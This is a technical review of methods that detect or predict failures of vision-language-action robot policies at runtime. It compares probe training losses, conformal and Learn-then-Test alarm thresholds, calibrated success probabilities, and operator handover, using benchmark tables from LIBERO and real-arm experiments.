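The failed rollout's peak should exceed the successful one's by a margin m. With a margin of 1, the value Park and colleagues used for π0, peaks of 0.8 for the failure and 0.3 for the success give a loss of 0.5. The loss doesn't require the early steps of a failed rollout to score high, so the good grasp can keep a low score. Training on this loss also pushes down the highest score in a successful rollout, which might occur when the robot hesitates and then recovers.

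Within each failed rollout, the other loss treats the largest jump in the score as the estimated onset of failure. It requires the average score from the onset on to exceed the average before it by a second margin. If the scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, the estimated onset is the fourth time step. The average is 0.13 before the onset and 0.75 from then on, and the difference of 0.62 satisfies the margin of 0.5 used for π0.

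This loss is somewhat circular, because the detector learns from an onset that its own scores determine. Used alone, it reached a balanced accuracy of only 58% for OpenVLA and 60% for π0. The loss that compares rollouts reached 83% and 86% alone, and using both losses raised this to 84% and 89%. The estimated onset evidently becomes useful only after the rollout comparison has made the scores informative.

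Park and colleagues also trained their network with the final outcome as the label for every step, and balanced accuracy dropped by about 19 percentage points for both policies. Hide-and-Seek's advantage over SAFE is much smaller than that. SAFE-MLP labels every step in the same way, yet averaged over familiar and held-out tasks, it was only about 4 points behind Hide-and-Seek for OpenVLA and 5 for π0. The effect of the labels seems to depend strongly on the rest of the training procedure. Memory also helped. When Park and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each window separately, balanced accuracy fell to 77% for OpenVLA and 74% for π0.

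The next table gives the balanced accuracy of failure detection in per cent, again first on familiar tasks and then on held-out ones. VLABench is another simulated benchmark, and the last two rows come from a real xArm 6 robot. The figures are averages over three thresholds, so they can't be compared directly with the ROC-AUCs above.

| Policy and test | Hide-and-Seek | SAFE-MLP | logpZO | Mahalanobis distance | Cosine distance |
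|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 85.2 / 83.4 | 82.3 / 77.5 | 65.8 / 54.5 | 67.0 / 51.3 | 75.8 / 63.9 |
| π0, LIBERO | 88.5 / 89.2 | 87.0 / 80.1 | 78.6 / 68.1 | 78.8 / 63.4 | 58.0 / 62.3 |
| π0.5, VLABench | 85.6 / 71.3 | 78.8 / 64.1 | 61.8 / 67.4 | 63.7 / 61.1 | 53.5 / 70.4 |
| π0.5, real cube tasks | 96.6 / 91.4 | 99.2 / 79.7 | 69.9 / 66.0 | 68.3 / 68.1 | 67.4 / 65.8 |
| π0.5, real kitchen tasks | 96.8 / 97.2 | 78.4 / 87.8 | 89.5 / 83.7 | 77.9 / 63.0 | 69.3 / 64.4 |

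Hide-and-Seek had the best average on held-out tasks in every row of the table, with a large lead on the real robot. On VLABench it beat the cosine distance by less than one point, and the cosine distance did far better on the held-out tasks than on the familiar ones. SAFE-MLP also did better on the held-out kitchen tasks than on the familiar ones. Held-out tasks can be easier to judge than familiar ones, and a test with only a few of them can't average out this difference in difficulty.

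Park and colleagues gave the distance-based methods activations from failed rollouts as well, to match the data their own method learned from. Their table therefore shows that a trained network can make better use of failures than a distance can, but like the table from *SAFE*, it doesn't include a detector built without failures.

### Training only on what comes before the mistake

An alarm is most useful before the robot makes its mistake. Podolinsky and colleagues suspected that training on activations from after the mistake teaches a probe what a failed rollout looks like, not what leads to one. For VLA-TuG, they therefore labelled every step before the onset of a failure as positive and left out the later steps of that rollout. This requires an onset time for every failure, which Gemini estimated from video at a cost of about one cent per failed episode.

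VLA-TuG is a recurrent network with a memory of 256 numbers, the same size as SAFE-LSTM's. It also predicts the type of failure and a description of the current action, but these extra outputs did not consistently improve detection.

To test their idea, Podolinsky and colleagues trained the same network with four sets of labels on GR00T-N1.7's rollouts in LIBERO-X. The scores are early-detection areas, and a coin toss at step zero would score 20. Each cell gives the score on familiar tasks, then the score on held-out tasks.

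| Steps labelled positive in a failed rollout | Single tasks held out | Combinations held out | Skills held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps up to onset, later ones left out | 67.9 / 40.2 | 67.0 / 47.0 | 67.8 / 39.0 |
| All steps | 49.7 / 38.4 | 48.0 / 31.3 | 52.1 / 21.6 |
| The last 2.4 seconds before onset, later ones left out | 48.8 / 39.9 | 47.6 / 36.6 | 46.4 / 25.5 |
| The last 2.4 seconds before onset and all later steps | 24.1 / 31.3 | 28.3 / 25.0 | 30.6 / 17.0 |

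Leaving out the aftermath helped a great deal in most of these tests. For π0.5 on LIBERO's Long tasks, labelling all steps was slightly better, but the difference was within the spread between splits.

The table appears to contradict Park and colleagues, whose method deliberately raises the scores after the onset and keeps the earlier ones low, because the two groups measured different things. Park and colleagues' balanced accuracy counts an alarm at any point in a failed rollout as correct, even long after the mistake. Podolinsky and colleagues give no credit for an alarm after the onset but full credit for one at step zero. The labels that worked best for them also mark the carrot's good grasp as a failure, as Park and colleagues complained, and the probe with labels limited to the final 2.4 seconds did worse. Labelling the opening steps as positive trains the probe to raise the alarm early,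 which improves its score on Podolinsky and colleagues' measure.

An early alarm may then reflect the difficulty of the task more than an approaching mistake. The LIBERO-X data contain about ten rollouts for each of 218 tasks, and 58% of all rollouts failed. A probe that learned which tasks the policy usually fails could flag their rollouts from the first image and score well on new rollouts of the same tasks, but it would lose that advantage on unfamiliar tasks. Comparing only rollouts of the same task would show how much of the early detection depends on recognizing the task.

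### Unfamiliar tasks and skills

Podolinsky and colleagues retrained the other detectors on the same data and gave them the same input, the averaged camera and instruction tokens. SAFE-LSTM and SAFE-MLP therefore did not use last-layer activations, the input they were introduced with in *SAFE*. The table gives early-detection areas for familiar tasks first, then for held-out tasks. The policies failed too rarely in ordinary scenes, so the Long tests also include scenes in which something blocks the main camera.

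| Test | Mahalanobis distance | Euclidean nearest neighbours | SAFE-MLP | SAFE-LSTM | VLA-TuG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO Long | 85.7 / 40.2 | 73.1 / 24.2 | 74.1 / 39.9 | 75.5 / 34.9 | 75.1 / 47.9 |
| GR00T, LIBERO Long | 70.7 / 29.2 | 56.0 / 23.1 | 62.9 / 39.2 | 74.1 / 51.2 | 70.5 / 47.4 |
| GR00T, single tasks held out | 69.6 / 30.6 | 70.5 / 28.5 | 59.3 / 42.3 | 64.6 / 40.4 | 67.9 / 40.2 |
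| GR00T, combinations held out | 64.4 / 22.3 | 65.4 / 19.7 | 53.7 / 46.2 | 64.7 / 41.2 | 67.0 / 47.0 |
| GR00T, skills held out | 71.2 / 15.9 | 68.5 / 19.0 | 56.8 / 23.5 | 62.5 / 30.1 | 67.8 / 39.0 |
| GR00T, real robot | 43.0 / 19.6 | 45.1 / 8.3 | 40.1 / 20.2 | 44.5 / 25.1 | 47.6 / 25.8 |

All the detectors scored much lower on held-out tasks, though SAFE-MLP dropped only a little when the new tasks just recombined familiar skills and objects. The two distances dropped the most. In several rows they matched or beat the trained networks on familiar tasks, but both scored below 20 on new skills. A detector whose score varied at random from step to step would usually get less than 20 too, because an alarm at any time in a successful rollout counts as false, while a correct alarm must come by the onset.

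VLA-TuG's clearest lead was on new skills. These scores are averages over eight skills, each held out in turn, with standard deviations of 7.0 for VLA-TuG and 8.5 for SAFE-LSTM. The labels probably explain much of the lead, but other details of training matter too. When Podolinsky and colleagues trained their own network with SAFE's labels, it scored 21.6 on new skills, well below SAFE-LSTM. On single new tasks, the trained detectors were nearly tied.

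The Mahalanobis distance in this test, like the one in *SAFE*, subtracts the distance to failed steps from the distance to successful ones. Suppose an activation is a single number, with successes centred on 0, failures on 4, and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. An activation of 0 is a typical success and scores 0 − 4 = −4. An activation of −10 is far from all the training data but scores 10 − 14 = −4, so the detector rates it as equally safe. The collapse of this score on new skills therefore doesn't show that novelty is useless for predicting failure there.

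A pure novelty score would use only the distance from successes, so it would give the second activation a 10. Such a score might not predict failure any better, since most activations in a new skill could look novel whether or not the robot succeeded, as happened with Agia and colleagues' resized boxes. The 15.9 in the table therefore measures how badly a comparison with old failures transfers to a new skill, not how well novelty alone would do.

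Podolinsky and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T for eight tabletop tasks on a real Kinova arm and recorded 399 rollouts, of which 254 failed. They trained the detectors on seven tasks and tested them on the eighth. VLA-TuG scored 25.8 (standard deviation 11.6) on the new task, barely better than the coin toss. Its lead over SAFE-LSTM was less than a point and disappeared when the researchers moved every onset one second later. Even on familiar tasks, VLA-TuG reached only 47.6, compared with about 68 in LIBERO-X.

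The kinds of failure may partly explain this. In LIBERO-X, 37% of failures involved the wrong object, and the policy's activations might show which object it has selected before the arm reaches it. On the real arm, 57% of failures were failed grasps, which can depend on a difference of a few millimetres at the last moment.

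## How does a score become an alarm, and what should the robot do then?

A detector produces a score at every step, but the robot has to either continue or stop. Someone must set the score threshold for stopping, usually before the robot has encountered any of the scenes the detector is meant to catch. Methods for setting the threshold differ in how much they guarantee about the resulting alarms.

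### From a percentile to a conformal threshold

The simplest method sets the alarm threshold at a percentile of the scores from a clean run, such as the 95th percentile that Mahato and Ren used. This fixes the share of steps above the threshold in that run, but it doesn't limit how many new rollouts will contain a false alarm. Their probe gave repeated warnings in clean episodes.

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about whole new rollouts. The engineer sets aside n successful rollouts as a calibration set and keeps only the highest score from each. To hold the false-alarm rate to a target α, the engineer uses the k-th smallest of these scores as the threshold, where

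k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose nine calibration rollouts have the highest scores

0.12, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.30, 0.34, 0.41, 0.52, 0.77

and the target is 20%. Then k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, and the threshold is 0.52. If a tenth successful rollout comes from the same source as the other nine, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the joint ranking. It exceeds 0.52 only if it takes one of the top two places, so the probability of a false alarm is 2/10.

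The guarantee doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the detector. Even a useless detector can meet it, because the rule doesn't limit missed failures.

A small calibration set limits how low the target can be. With a 10% target, the threshold in the example rises to 0.77. With a 5% target, k is 10, but there are only nine scores, so the threshold becomes infinite and the alarm never sounds. A 5% target needs at least 19 successful rollouts.

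The 20% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. If the nine rollouts happen to have low scores, the threshold will be too low, and about 44% of calibration sets of this size would give a true false-alarm rate above 20%. With more rollouts, the true rate gets closer to 20%, but it is still higher than 20% nearly half the time.

### A threshold that changes over time

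A constant threshold doesn't suit a score that normally rises during a rollout, such as SAFE-MLP's, which is a running total. If successful rollouts typically reach 2 at step 20 and 10 at step 100, a score of 6 at step 20 is three times the usual value, but a threshold of 12 would not raise an alarm.

A functional conformal band replaces the constant with a curve:

h_t = μ_t + q · w_t.

Here μ_t is the average score of successful rollouts at step t, w_t reflects how much their scores vary at that step, and q is the same at every step. To find q, the engineer takes each calibration rollout's largest upward deviation from the average, measured in units of w_t, and applies the same ranking rule as before. A new successful rollout then stays below the entire curve with probability about 1 − α. The band allows earlier alarms, but its guarantee still covers only false alarms.

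### Limiting missed failures as well

Podolinsky and colleagues used a stronger method, Learn-then-Test, to set the threshold for their failure predictor, VLA-TuG. The engineer chooses the maximum share α of successful rollouts that may raise an alarm and the minimum share β of failures that must be flagged at or before their onset. The calibration set must therefore include failures with labelled onset times.

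The method starts from the assumption that a candidate threshold misses at least one target, and accepts the threshold only if the calibration data make that very unlikely. With n_s successes and n_f failures, it computes

p = max{ P[Bin(n_s, α) ≤ false alarms], P[Bin(n_f, 1 − β) ≤ failures not flagged in time] },

where Bin(n, r) is the number of events in n independent trials that each have probability r. A small p means that such good results would be rare if the threshold really missed a target.

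Podolinsky and colleagues tried 181 thresholds in 40 series of tests. Each series began at a different threshold and moved upwards until a test failed. They allowed a 10% chance of error overall, which left 0.25% for each series. With 80 successes, 100 failures, and targets of 20% for false alarms and 35% for early detection, a threshold passes only if it gives at most six false alarms (7.5%) and flags at least 50 failures (50%) in time. Both requirements are much stricter than the targets.

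There is at least a 90% probability that every accepted threshold meets both targets. Podolinsky and colleagues used the accepted threshold with the most early detections. If no threshold passes, the engineer learns before deployment that the detector and the data can't support the targets. This can easily happen with little data. On the real arm, each calibration set had only 12 to 14 successes. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would raise no alarms in 14 successes 4.4% of the time, so even a calibration set with no false alarms could not certify a 20% target.

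### Why shifted scenes strain the guarantee

The conformal and Learn-then-Test guarantees both require rollouts to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change how probable the observed scores are. Independent rollouts of the same policy, on the same mix of tasks and scenes, meet this condition. Moving the camera after calibration can violate it. If the new view raised each of the nine calibration rollouts' highest scores by 0.2, four of them would exceed the old threshold of 0.52, and the false-alarm rate would be 44% instead of 20%.

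How much this matters depends on what the detector is meant to detect. For a detector of unfamiliar scenes, the negative cases are ordinary scenes, which the engineer can use for calibration. If a moved camera pushes scores above the threshold, the alarm is correct. For a failure predictor, the negative cases also include successful rollouts with a moved camera, which a calibration set of ordinary scenes doesn't represent. The false-alarm guarantee then doesn't apply in unfamiliar scenes, where people most need the predictor.

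Podolinsky and colleagues measured the effect with 14 training runs of VLA-TuG on GR00T's rollouts in LIBERO-X, with 158 to 209 calibration rollouts per run. For each false-alarm target, they chose the highest early-detection target that Learn-then-Test could certify in at least half of the runs. The table compares Learn-then-Test with a conformal threshold on each rollout's highest score. Both use the same detector and are tested on tasks that appear in neither training nor calibration. All figures except the number of certified runs are percentages. The Learn-then-Test percentages cover only certified runs, while those for the conformal threshold cover all 14.

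| False-alarm target | Early-detection target | Certified runs | Learn-then-Test: runs meeting false-alarm target | Learn-then-Test: false alarms / early detections | Conformal: runs meeting target | Conformal: false alarms / early detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 0 | – | – | 50 | 15.6 / 35.3 |
| 15 | 15 | 7 | 86 | 9.8 / 27.1 | 14 | 25.8 / 50.7 |
| 20 | 35 | 7 | 71 | 15.5 / 37.0 | 21 | 37.2 / 61.8 |
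| 25 | 35 | 8 | 75 | 22.7 / 49.2 | 7 | 48.7 / 72.1 |
| 30 | 45 | 7 | 86 | 24.5 / 50.6 | 0 | 56.9 / 77.3 |
| 40 | 55 | 10 | 60 | 43.3 / 66.6 | 0 | 69.8 / 84.9 |
| 50 | 65 | 10 | 40 | 59.2 / 77.6 | 0 | 79.2 / 89.8 |

At false-alarm targets of 15% and above, Learn-then-Test met the target in 40 to 86% of the runs where it certified a threshold, and it met the early-detection target in 57 to 90% of them. The constant conformal threshold met the false-alarm target in at most 21% of runs, and the time-varying band did little better, at no more than 29%. Learn-then-Test certified no threshold in four to seven of the runs at these targets, and it never certified one at the 10% target.

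Much of Learn-then-Test's advantage probably comes from its safety margin. It uses a more cautious threshold on the same scores, with no extra information about the new tasks. With a 30% target, it gave 24.5% false alarms and 50.6% early detections. The conformal threshold gave almost the same rates with a 15% target. The averages cover different sets of runs, but an engineer could probably get a similar result by giving the simpler conformal method a stricter target.

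On familiar tasks, every certified run met both targets, while the conformal threshold met its own target in only 57 to 71% of runs. This is consistent with the conformal guarantee, which holds on average across calibration sets and should hold in only a little over half of individual sets of this size. The test on new tasks is effectively smaller than 14 runs, because six of the runs reused the same two groups of held-out tasks.

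### SAFECAST adds disturbed rollouts

Another approach is to make the calibration set more like the scenes the robot will meet. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) slightly altered known conditions and ran the policy again to produce rollouts they call contrast sets. In LIBERO's Spatial tasks, they added distractor objects not mentioned in the instruction and outside the robot's normal path. They also had ChatGPT reword each instruction in three ways without changing its meaning. Each new rollout got its own success or failure label, because the alteration could change the outcome.

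To avoid near-duplicates in the training data, a rollout was kept only if the path of the robot's hand differed enough from those already collected for the same task and outcome. Paths were compared using dynamic time warping, which matches two movements even when one is slower than the other.

The detector is a small network of the kind used in *SAFE*, with a time-varying conformal band. Rajaprakash and colleagues added the altered rollouts to its training data, its calibration set, or both. They tested each version on 2,406 LIBERO-Plus rollouts per policy, in which π0 failed 36% of the time and OpenVLA 71%. They also tested on a Franka arm with DROID, a hardware set-up for robot research. The shifts there included new objects and tasks, clutter, and changes in lighting and starting position. They first fine-tuned π0 on 20 demonstrations because it had never succeeded on this arm, but they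 used π0-FAST as released.

The table gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for detecting failure, averaged over target false-alarm rates from 10 to 90% and over 30 random seeds.

| Detector | π0, simulation | OpenVLA, simulation | π0, real arm | π0-FAST, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on every rollout | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| *SAFE* | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Altered rollouts in training only | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
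| Altered rollouts in calibration only | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Altered rollouts in both | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

Altered rollouts helped on average in every setting, and most of the gain came from using them in training. These averages include very lax thresholds that few people would use. At a 10% target, adding altered rollouts to both stages raised F1 from 0.81 to 0.90 for π0 in simulation and from 0.88 to 0.94 for OpenVLA. For π0 on the real arm, F1 rose only from 0.17 to 0.30, and no version matched the F1 from raising an alarm on every rollout at any target tested.

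Rajaprakash and colleagues also report higher ROC-AUC for the full method. In simulation it rose from 0.33 to 0.45 for π0 and from 0.59 to 0.80 for OpenVLA, though the OpenVLA gain was not significant after they corrected for running 12 tests. On the real arm it rose from 0.26 to 0.38 for π0 and from 0.55 to 0.67 for π0-FAST. They seem to have computed ROC-AUC over only the thresholds they tried, because a detector that raises an alarm on every rollout scores 0 instead of the usual 0.5, so a value below 0.5 doesn't mean worse than chance. The choice of threshold also affects the result. Changing only the calibration set raised π0's ROC-AUC in simulation from 0.33 to 0.44, with the same probe and scores.

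The extra data may have helped simply because it contained more failures. π0's ordinary training rollouts included only 16, and the altered ones added 15. A control that added 15 ordinary failures instead would show whether the alterations themselves matter.

More variety did not reliably help either. Rajaprakash and colleagues tried new lighting, tabletop textures and sentence structures, but pooling them generally did worse than using the original distractors and rewordings. The main exception was ROC-AUC for π0. Combining visual and language changes gave the best F1 for both policies, but for π0 its ROC-AUC was 0.28, compared with 0.47 for visual changes alone.

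A probe trained entirely in simulation and calibrated on altered rollouts from the real arm had an F1 of 0.52 on real π0 rollouts, compared with 0.48 for a probe trained and calibrated only on the smaller set of real data. Training in simulation could save a good deal of robot time, though the improvement in F1 is small.

Calibrating on altered rollouts does not restore the formal guarantee, as Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge, and the detector may still do badly on shifts left out of the calibration set. For π0 in simulation, that set held 45 ordinary and 53 altered successful rollouts. Even if these perfectly represented future shifts, a threshold set on all of them would control only the overall false-alarm rate for the mixture. The rate could exceed the target on altered scenes while staying below it on ordinary ones.

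### VLAConf gives a probability of success

An alarm is easier to act on if the score is a probability. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that the current rollout will succeed. It averages the policy's image tokens and instruction tokens separately, then combines the two averages with the robot's state. A small network trained only on successful demonstrations turns the result into a novelty score.

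This network learns to predict coin flips. Each timestep in the training data gets a random vector of +1s and −1s, which the network tries to reproduce from the activations. If a pattern of activations occurs once, the network can learn its vector exactly, and the output's average squared entry is 1. If the same pattern occurs n times with different random vectors, the best prediction is their mean, whose expected average squared entry is 1/n. A longer output vector therefore indicates a rarer pattern. For a pattern that never occurred in training, the score depends on how the network extrapolates. The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after a lift.

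Huang and colleagues take the mean or maximum score so far, u, and convert it into a probability of success:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(a·u − b)).

They fit only a and b on labelled successes and failures. With a = 2 and b = 3, for example, a score of 0.5 gives an 88% chance of success and a score of 2 gives 27%.

For π0.5, averaged over three LIBERO suites, VLAConf's ROC-AUC for failure was 0.88, against 0.73 for a logistic regression on the same policy's activations. Its Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better), was 0.068, compared with 0.094 for always predicting the average success rate. The constant prediction had a lower calibration error, 0.017 against 0.062, because it matches the overall success rate even though it doesn't distinguish between rollouts.

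The step number may account for part of VLAConf's advantage. When Huang and colleagues removed it, OpenVLA-OFT's Brier score rose only from 0.161 to 0.169 before the robot moved, but from 0.107 to 0.166 halfway through execution. If halfway refers to each rollout's own length, failed rollouts were generally at a later step, so the step number would help identify them.

VLAConf also did well on LIBERO-Plus, with Brier scores of 0.033 for OpenVLA-OFT and 0.041 for π0.5. But Huang and colleagues refitted a and b for each shifted suite on labelled rollouts from that suite, so the results don't show that the probabilities would be right in kinds of scenes without labelled rollouts.

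Tests on a real Franka arm were much less encouraging. The Brier score was 0.053 for placing a cup (48 of 50 attempts succeeded), 0.155 for putting a toy duck in a cooker (43 of 53) and 0.271 for folding a towel (24 of 48). Someone who knew each task's success rate and predicted it every time would have scored slightly better on all three tasks, with 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250.

### When shifted scenes are rare

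Even a threshold that works as intended can produce mostly false alarms. Take the 84.6% detection rate and 6.2% false-alarm rate of Zhu and colleagues' scene classifier, and suppose a robot meets 10,000 scenes, of which 2% are shifted:

| | Scenes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 200 | 169 |
| Familiar | 9,800 | 608 |
| Total | 10,000 | 777 |

Only 169 of the 777 alarms, about 22%, are correct, and the classifier misses 31 shifted scenes. An alarm counts as correct here as long as the scene is shifted. For half the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1.7%.

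The same arithmetic applies to failure predictors. Learn-then-Test bounds both error rates, so Podolinsky and colleagues could calculate the minimum share of alarms that would be correct. Their targets were false alarms on at most 20% of successful rollouts and early detection of at least 35% of failures. Because about 58% of the LIBERO-X rollouts failed, the minimum was 71%. If only 5% had failed, the same targets would have given a minimum of 8%.

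If 22% of alarms are correct, there are about 3.6 false alarms for each correct one. Interrupting the robot is then worthwhile only if the benefit of a correct alarm is at least 3.6 times the harm of a false one. A short pause may meet that condition even if calling an operator would not. The pause could also allow a second check. If another detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 79% of the alarms that both raised would be correct, but both would raise an alarm on only 72% of shifted scenes. Two detectors that use the same activations would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

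### Pausing, asking for help and handing over

A robot can act on an alarm only if the alarm comes in time. VLA-TuG needs about 0.12 milliseconds on a graphics card to turn activations into a score, while each action chunk takes 120 milliseconds on the real arm and 400 in simulation. The score is ready before the chunk starts, so the robot can hold back the movement.

Podolinsky and colleagues used this time to pause the policy, correct the arm and let the policy continue. In one simulated task, the robot was supposed to put the largest bowl in the left compartment of a drainer but was heading for the right one. After the alarm, they moved the gripper to the left, and the resumed policy succeeded. On the real arm, they pointed the wrist camera towards a mushroom that the gripper would otherwise have missed.

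Podolinsky and colleagues demonstrated these corrections but did not evaluate them systematically, so any gain in task success is unmeasured. A few successful examples can't show how often a correction fails or spoils a rollout that would have succeeded. Choosing the right correction automatically may also be hard. On new real-arm tasks, VLA-TuG identified the type of failure with a balanced accuracy of 21.7%, compared with 20% for guessing.

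Huang and colleagues made a controlled comparison of requests for help. On LIBERO's Goal tasks, π0.5 could hand over once per rollout to an expert policy, which took control for up to four action chunks and then returned it. They used the same 300 test rollouts for every way of choosing when to ask:

| How the handover was chosen | Rollouts with help | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0% | 88.7% |
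| At random | 9.0% | 89.7% |
| At a fixed time | 9.0% | 91.0% |
| DeepSVDD, another novelty score | 10.0% | 93.0% |
| VLAConf | 10.0% | 94.7% |

Helping the rollouts selected with VLAConf added 18 successes, while helping randomly selected ones added three, so the choice of rollouts clearly mattered. VLAConf's five-rollout lead over the other novelty score is much weaker evidence that it is the better score for selecting rollouts. Helping more rollouts didn't always raise the success rate, which was only 92.0% when VLAConf was used to select 30% of rollouts for help.

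The comparison was also easier than real use. Huang and colleagues first recorded complete rollouts without help, ranked them by their highest risk score, and then gave help to the riskiest share. They describe the analysis as retrospective because nobody can tell during a task whether the rollout will end up in the top 10%. The analysis also used the standard Goal tasks, so it does not measure what help would add in shifted scenes.

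In Moletta and colleagues' takeover experiments, the operator overrode the policy without waiting for an alarm, by pressing a trigger on a virtual-reality controller, and returned control by releasing it. The policy was a small diffusion policy, not a VLA. The system saved each correction for retraining, along with the observations just before it.

They compared the retrained policies with ones trained on the same number of demonstrations but no takeovers, using the same ten object arrangements for each. With 40 demonstrations, the policy that had learned from takeovers moved an average of 35.4 grams of rice in 45 seconds, compared with 19.8 grams for the other. With 60, the policies moved 49.2 and 41.0 grams, and the recordings that included takeovers were 46% shorter in total. These gains come from retraining on corrections, so they don't show how many tasks an alarm would save while the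 original policy is running.

Moletta and colleagues examined afterwards whether the Mahalanobis distance could have been used to decide when the operator should step in. In one rice-scooping trial, the weakest policy's distance rose to about 160 when the spoon left the target bowl and the robot got stuck, while two better policies started at around 40. But the distance also peaked for both better policies near the end of the trial, probably because the arm stopped abruptly and shook the camera. A threshold below those peaks would have caused false alarms.

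## Does an out-of-distribution scene mean that the robot will fail?

An unfamiliar scene makes failure more likely but far from certain. OpenVLA failed in 649 (46%) of the 1,400 rollouts that Zhu and colleagues ran under distribution shift. Whether the robot should act on a detector's flag depends on how much more often the policy fails in flagged scenes than in others, and on how serious a failure would be.

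### Failure rates by kind of shift

Zhu and colleagues ran 200 rollouts for each of seven kinds of shift. Failures were most common when the camera was moved (77.5% of rollouts) and least common when the layout changed (27.5%). The other five kinds (new backgrounds, changed lighting, sensor noise, rewritten instructions and new starting positions of the arm) had an average failure rate of 43.9%. Knowing both the task and the kind of shift was not enough to tell whether a given rollout would fail, because every combination produced both successes and failures.

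Failure rates also depend on how severe the shifts are. On LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA failed in 99% of scenes with a moved camera and about 72% of those with a changed layout. LIBERO-Plus leans towards hard scenes, while Zhu and colleagues drew their own sample, which probably explains part of the difference.

*MolmoSpaces* (2026), which describes a large collection of simulated environments, reports that changing the light intensity had little effect on how well newer policies picked up objects, probably because the policies had trained on artificially altered images. But covering the third-person camera cut π0.5's success rate to 20%, and covering the wrist camera cut it to 2%.

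Unfamiliar objects can be nearly as damaging. In *Failing Forward* (2026), a π0.5 policy trained only on successful demonstrations lifted an unfamiliar cylinder in 14.7% of trials and sorted unfamiliar fruit among clutter in 10.7%. Further training on corrected failures raised these rates to 53.3% and 54.7%. *ReCoVLA* (2026) tested a policy after swapping objects for others, such as a pumpkin for a tomato. The original policy succeeded in 10% of trials on average, and a version with a failure-recovery method succeeded in 53.3%. In both cases, the failure rate fell by nearly half even though the test scenes differed from the original demonstrations as much as before. A measure of that difference can't reflect the improvement.

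### What a flag says about failure

Zhu and colleagues' scene detector looked at each shifted scene before the robot moved. The outcomes divide as follows:

| Shifted scenes | Rollouts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as unfamiliar | 1,184 | 604 | 51% |
| Not flagged | 216 | 45 | 21% |
| All | 1,400 | 649 | 46% |

OpenVLA failed about two and a half times as often in flagged scenes as in those the detector missed. But the flag is a poor predictor of failure, because it marks 77% of the successes as well as 93% of the failures. For a yes-or-no flag, ROC-AUC is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. Here it is 0.58, not far above chance.

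The mix of shifts explains some of the difference in failure rate between flagged and unflagged rollouts. The detector flagged every rollout with a moved camera, the most harmful kind of shift, and missed 39% of those with a changed layout, the least harmful. The mix can't explain all of the difference, because every kind of shift had a failure rate of at least 27.5%. If the flag were related to failure only through the kind of shift, at least 27.5% of the unflagged rollouts should have failed, but only 21% did. A likely reason is that milder shifts both look more familiar and do less harm, although differences between tasks may also contribute.

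Zhu and colleagues' failure analysis covers only shifted scenes and leaves out the 500 familiar ones, including the 31 that the detector wrongly flagged, so it can't show how much a flag raises the risk of failure above that of an ordinary scene. Ordinary scenes can be risky too, as Mahato and Ren's clean runs showed, and some shifts, such as their change of colours, cause no failures.

Using novelty to predict failure rests on an assumption that Huang and colleagues state explicitly for VLAConf. Take two rollouts, a and b, with the same instruction and at the same stage of the task. Let m(a) and m(b) measure how common their activations are among successful executions. The assumption is

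m(a) ≥ m(b) ⇒ P(success | a) ≥ P(success | b).

Huang and colleagues argue that this follows from imitation learning, since the policy was repeatedly trained on successful behaviour from the more common states. The difference between 51% and 21% supports the assumption as a tendency, but not as a strict rule. Suppose rollout a has the usual tablecloth but the gripper is a few millimetres off the mug's handle, while rollout b has a new tablecloth and a secure grip. The activations in rollout a may well be more common, but rollout b is more likely to succeed.

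*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* claims that novelty in a policy's own features indicates failure better than novelty in the raw images. It also acknowledges that recent policies can often handle brief or mild departures from their training data.

A flag based on the first image, like Zhu and colleagues', can also become outdated. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) describes tests in which the world changes partway through a task. The change lowered π0.5's success rate from 79.7% to 65.7%. SmolVLA, a weaker policy, failed 56.1% of the tasks it had solved without the change.

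### Updating the risk as the robot moves

VLA-Scope has a second stage that uses 53 numbers to estimate the risk of failure during the rollout. Seven represent the first stage's prediction of the kind of shift. Another 14 summarise the commands so far: the average size of each of the six movement components, their average change from one command to the next, the average gripper command, and how often the gripper switches between opening and closing.

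The remaining 32 numbers come from the activations. At every step i, the system saves OpenVLA's final-layer vector hᵢ at the last token of the prompt. After k actions, it averages the vectors from step 10 onwards,

h̄ₖ = (h₁₀ + h₁₁ + … + hₖ) / (k − 9),

and principal component analysis reduces the 4,096 numbers in this average to 32. A logistic regression then turns all 53 numbers into a risk between 0 and 1. It learns from the final outcome of each training rollout, and every rollout carries the same total weight however long it lasted.

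On held-out tasks, the ROC-AUC for predicting failure rose from 0.685 after 10 actions to 0.850 after 60. All 1,400 rollouts were still running at step 60, so the gain reflects the extra evidence. A version that used only the predicted kind of shift reached 0.674 at step 60. Most of the information the full predictor uses by then must therefore come from the rollout itself.

At step 60, the risk score was above the 0.5 threshold in 71% of the failures and 12.5% of the successes. This separates the two much better than the scene flag, which was raised in 93% of the failures and 77% of the successes. But the risk score fluctuates, and by step 60 it had crossed the threshold at least once in 84% of the failures and 51% of the successes. A robot that stopped at the first crossing would therefore interrupt about half of its successful rollouts. The complete two-stage system also doesn't compute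 a risk score for scenes that pass as familiar, so 45 of the failures get no score.

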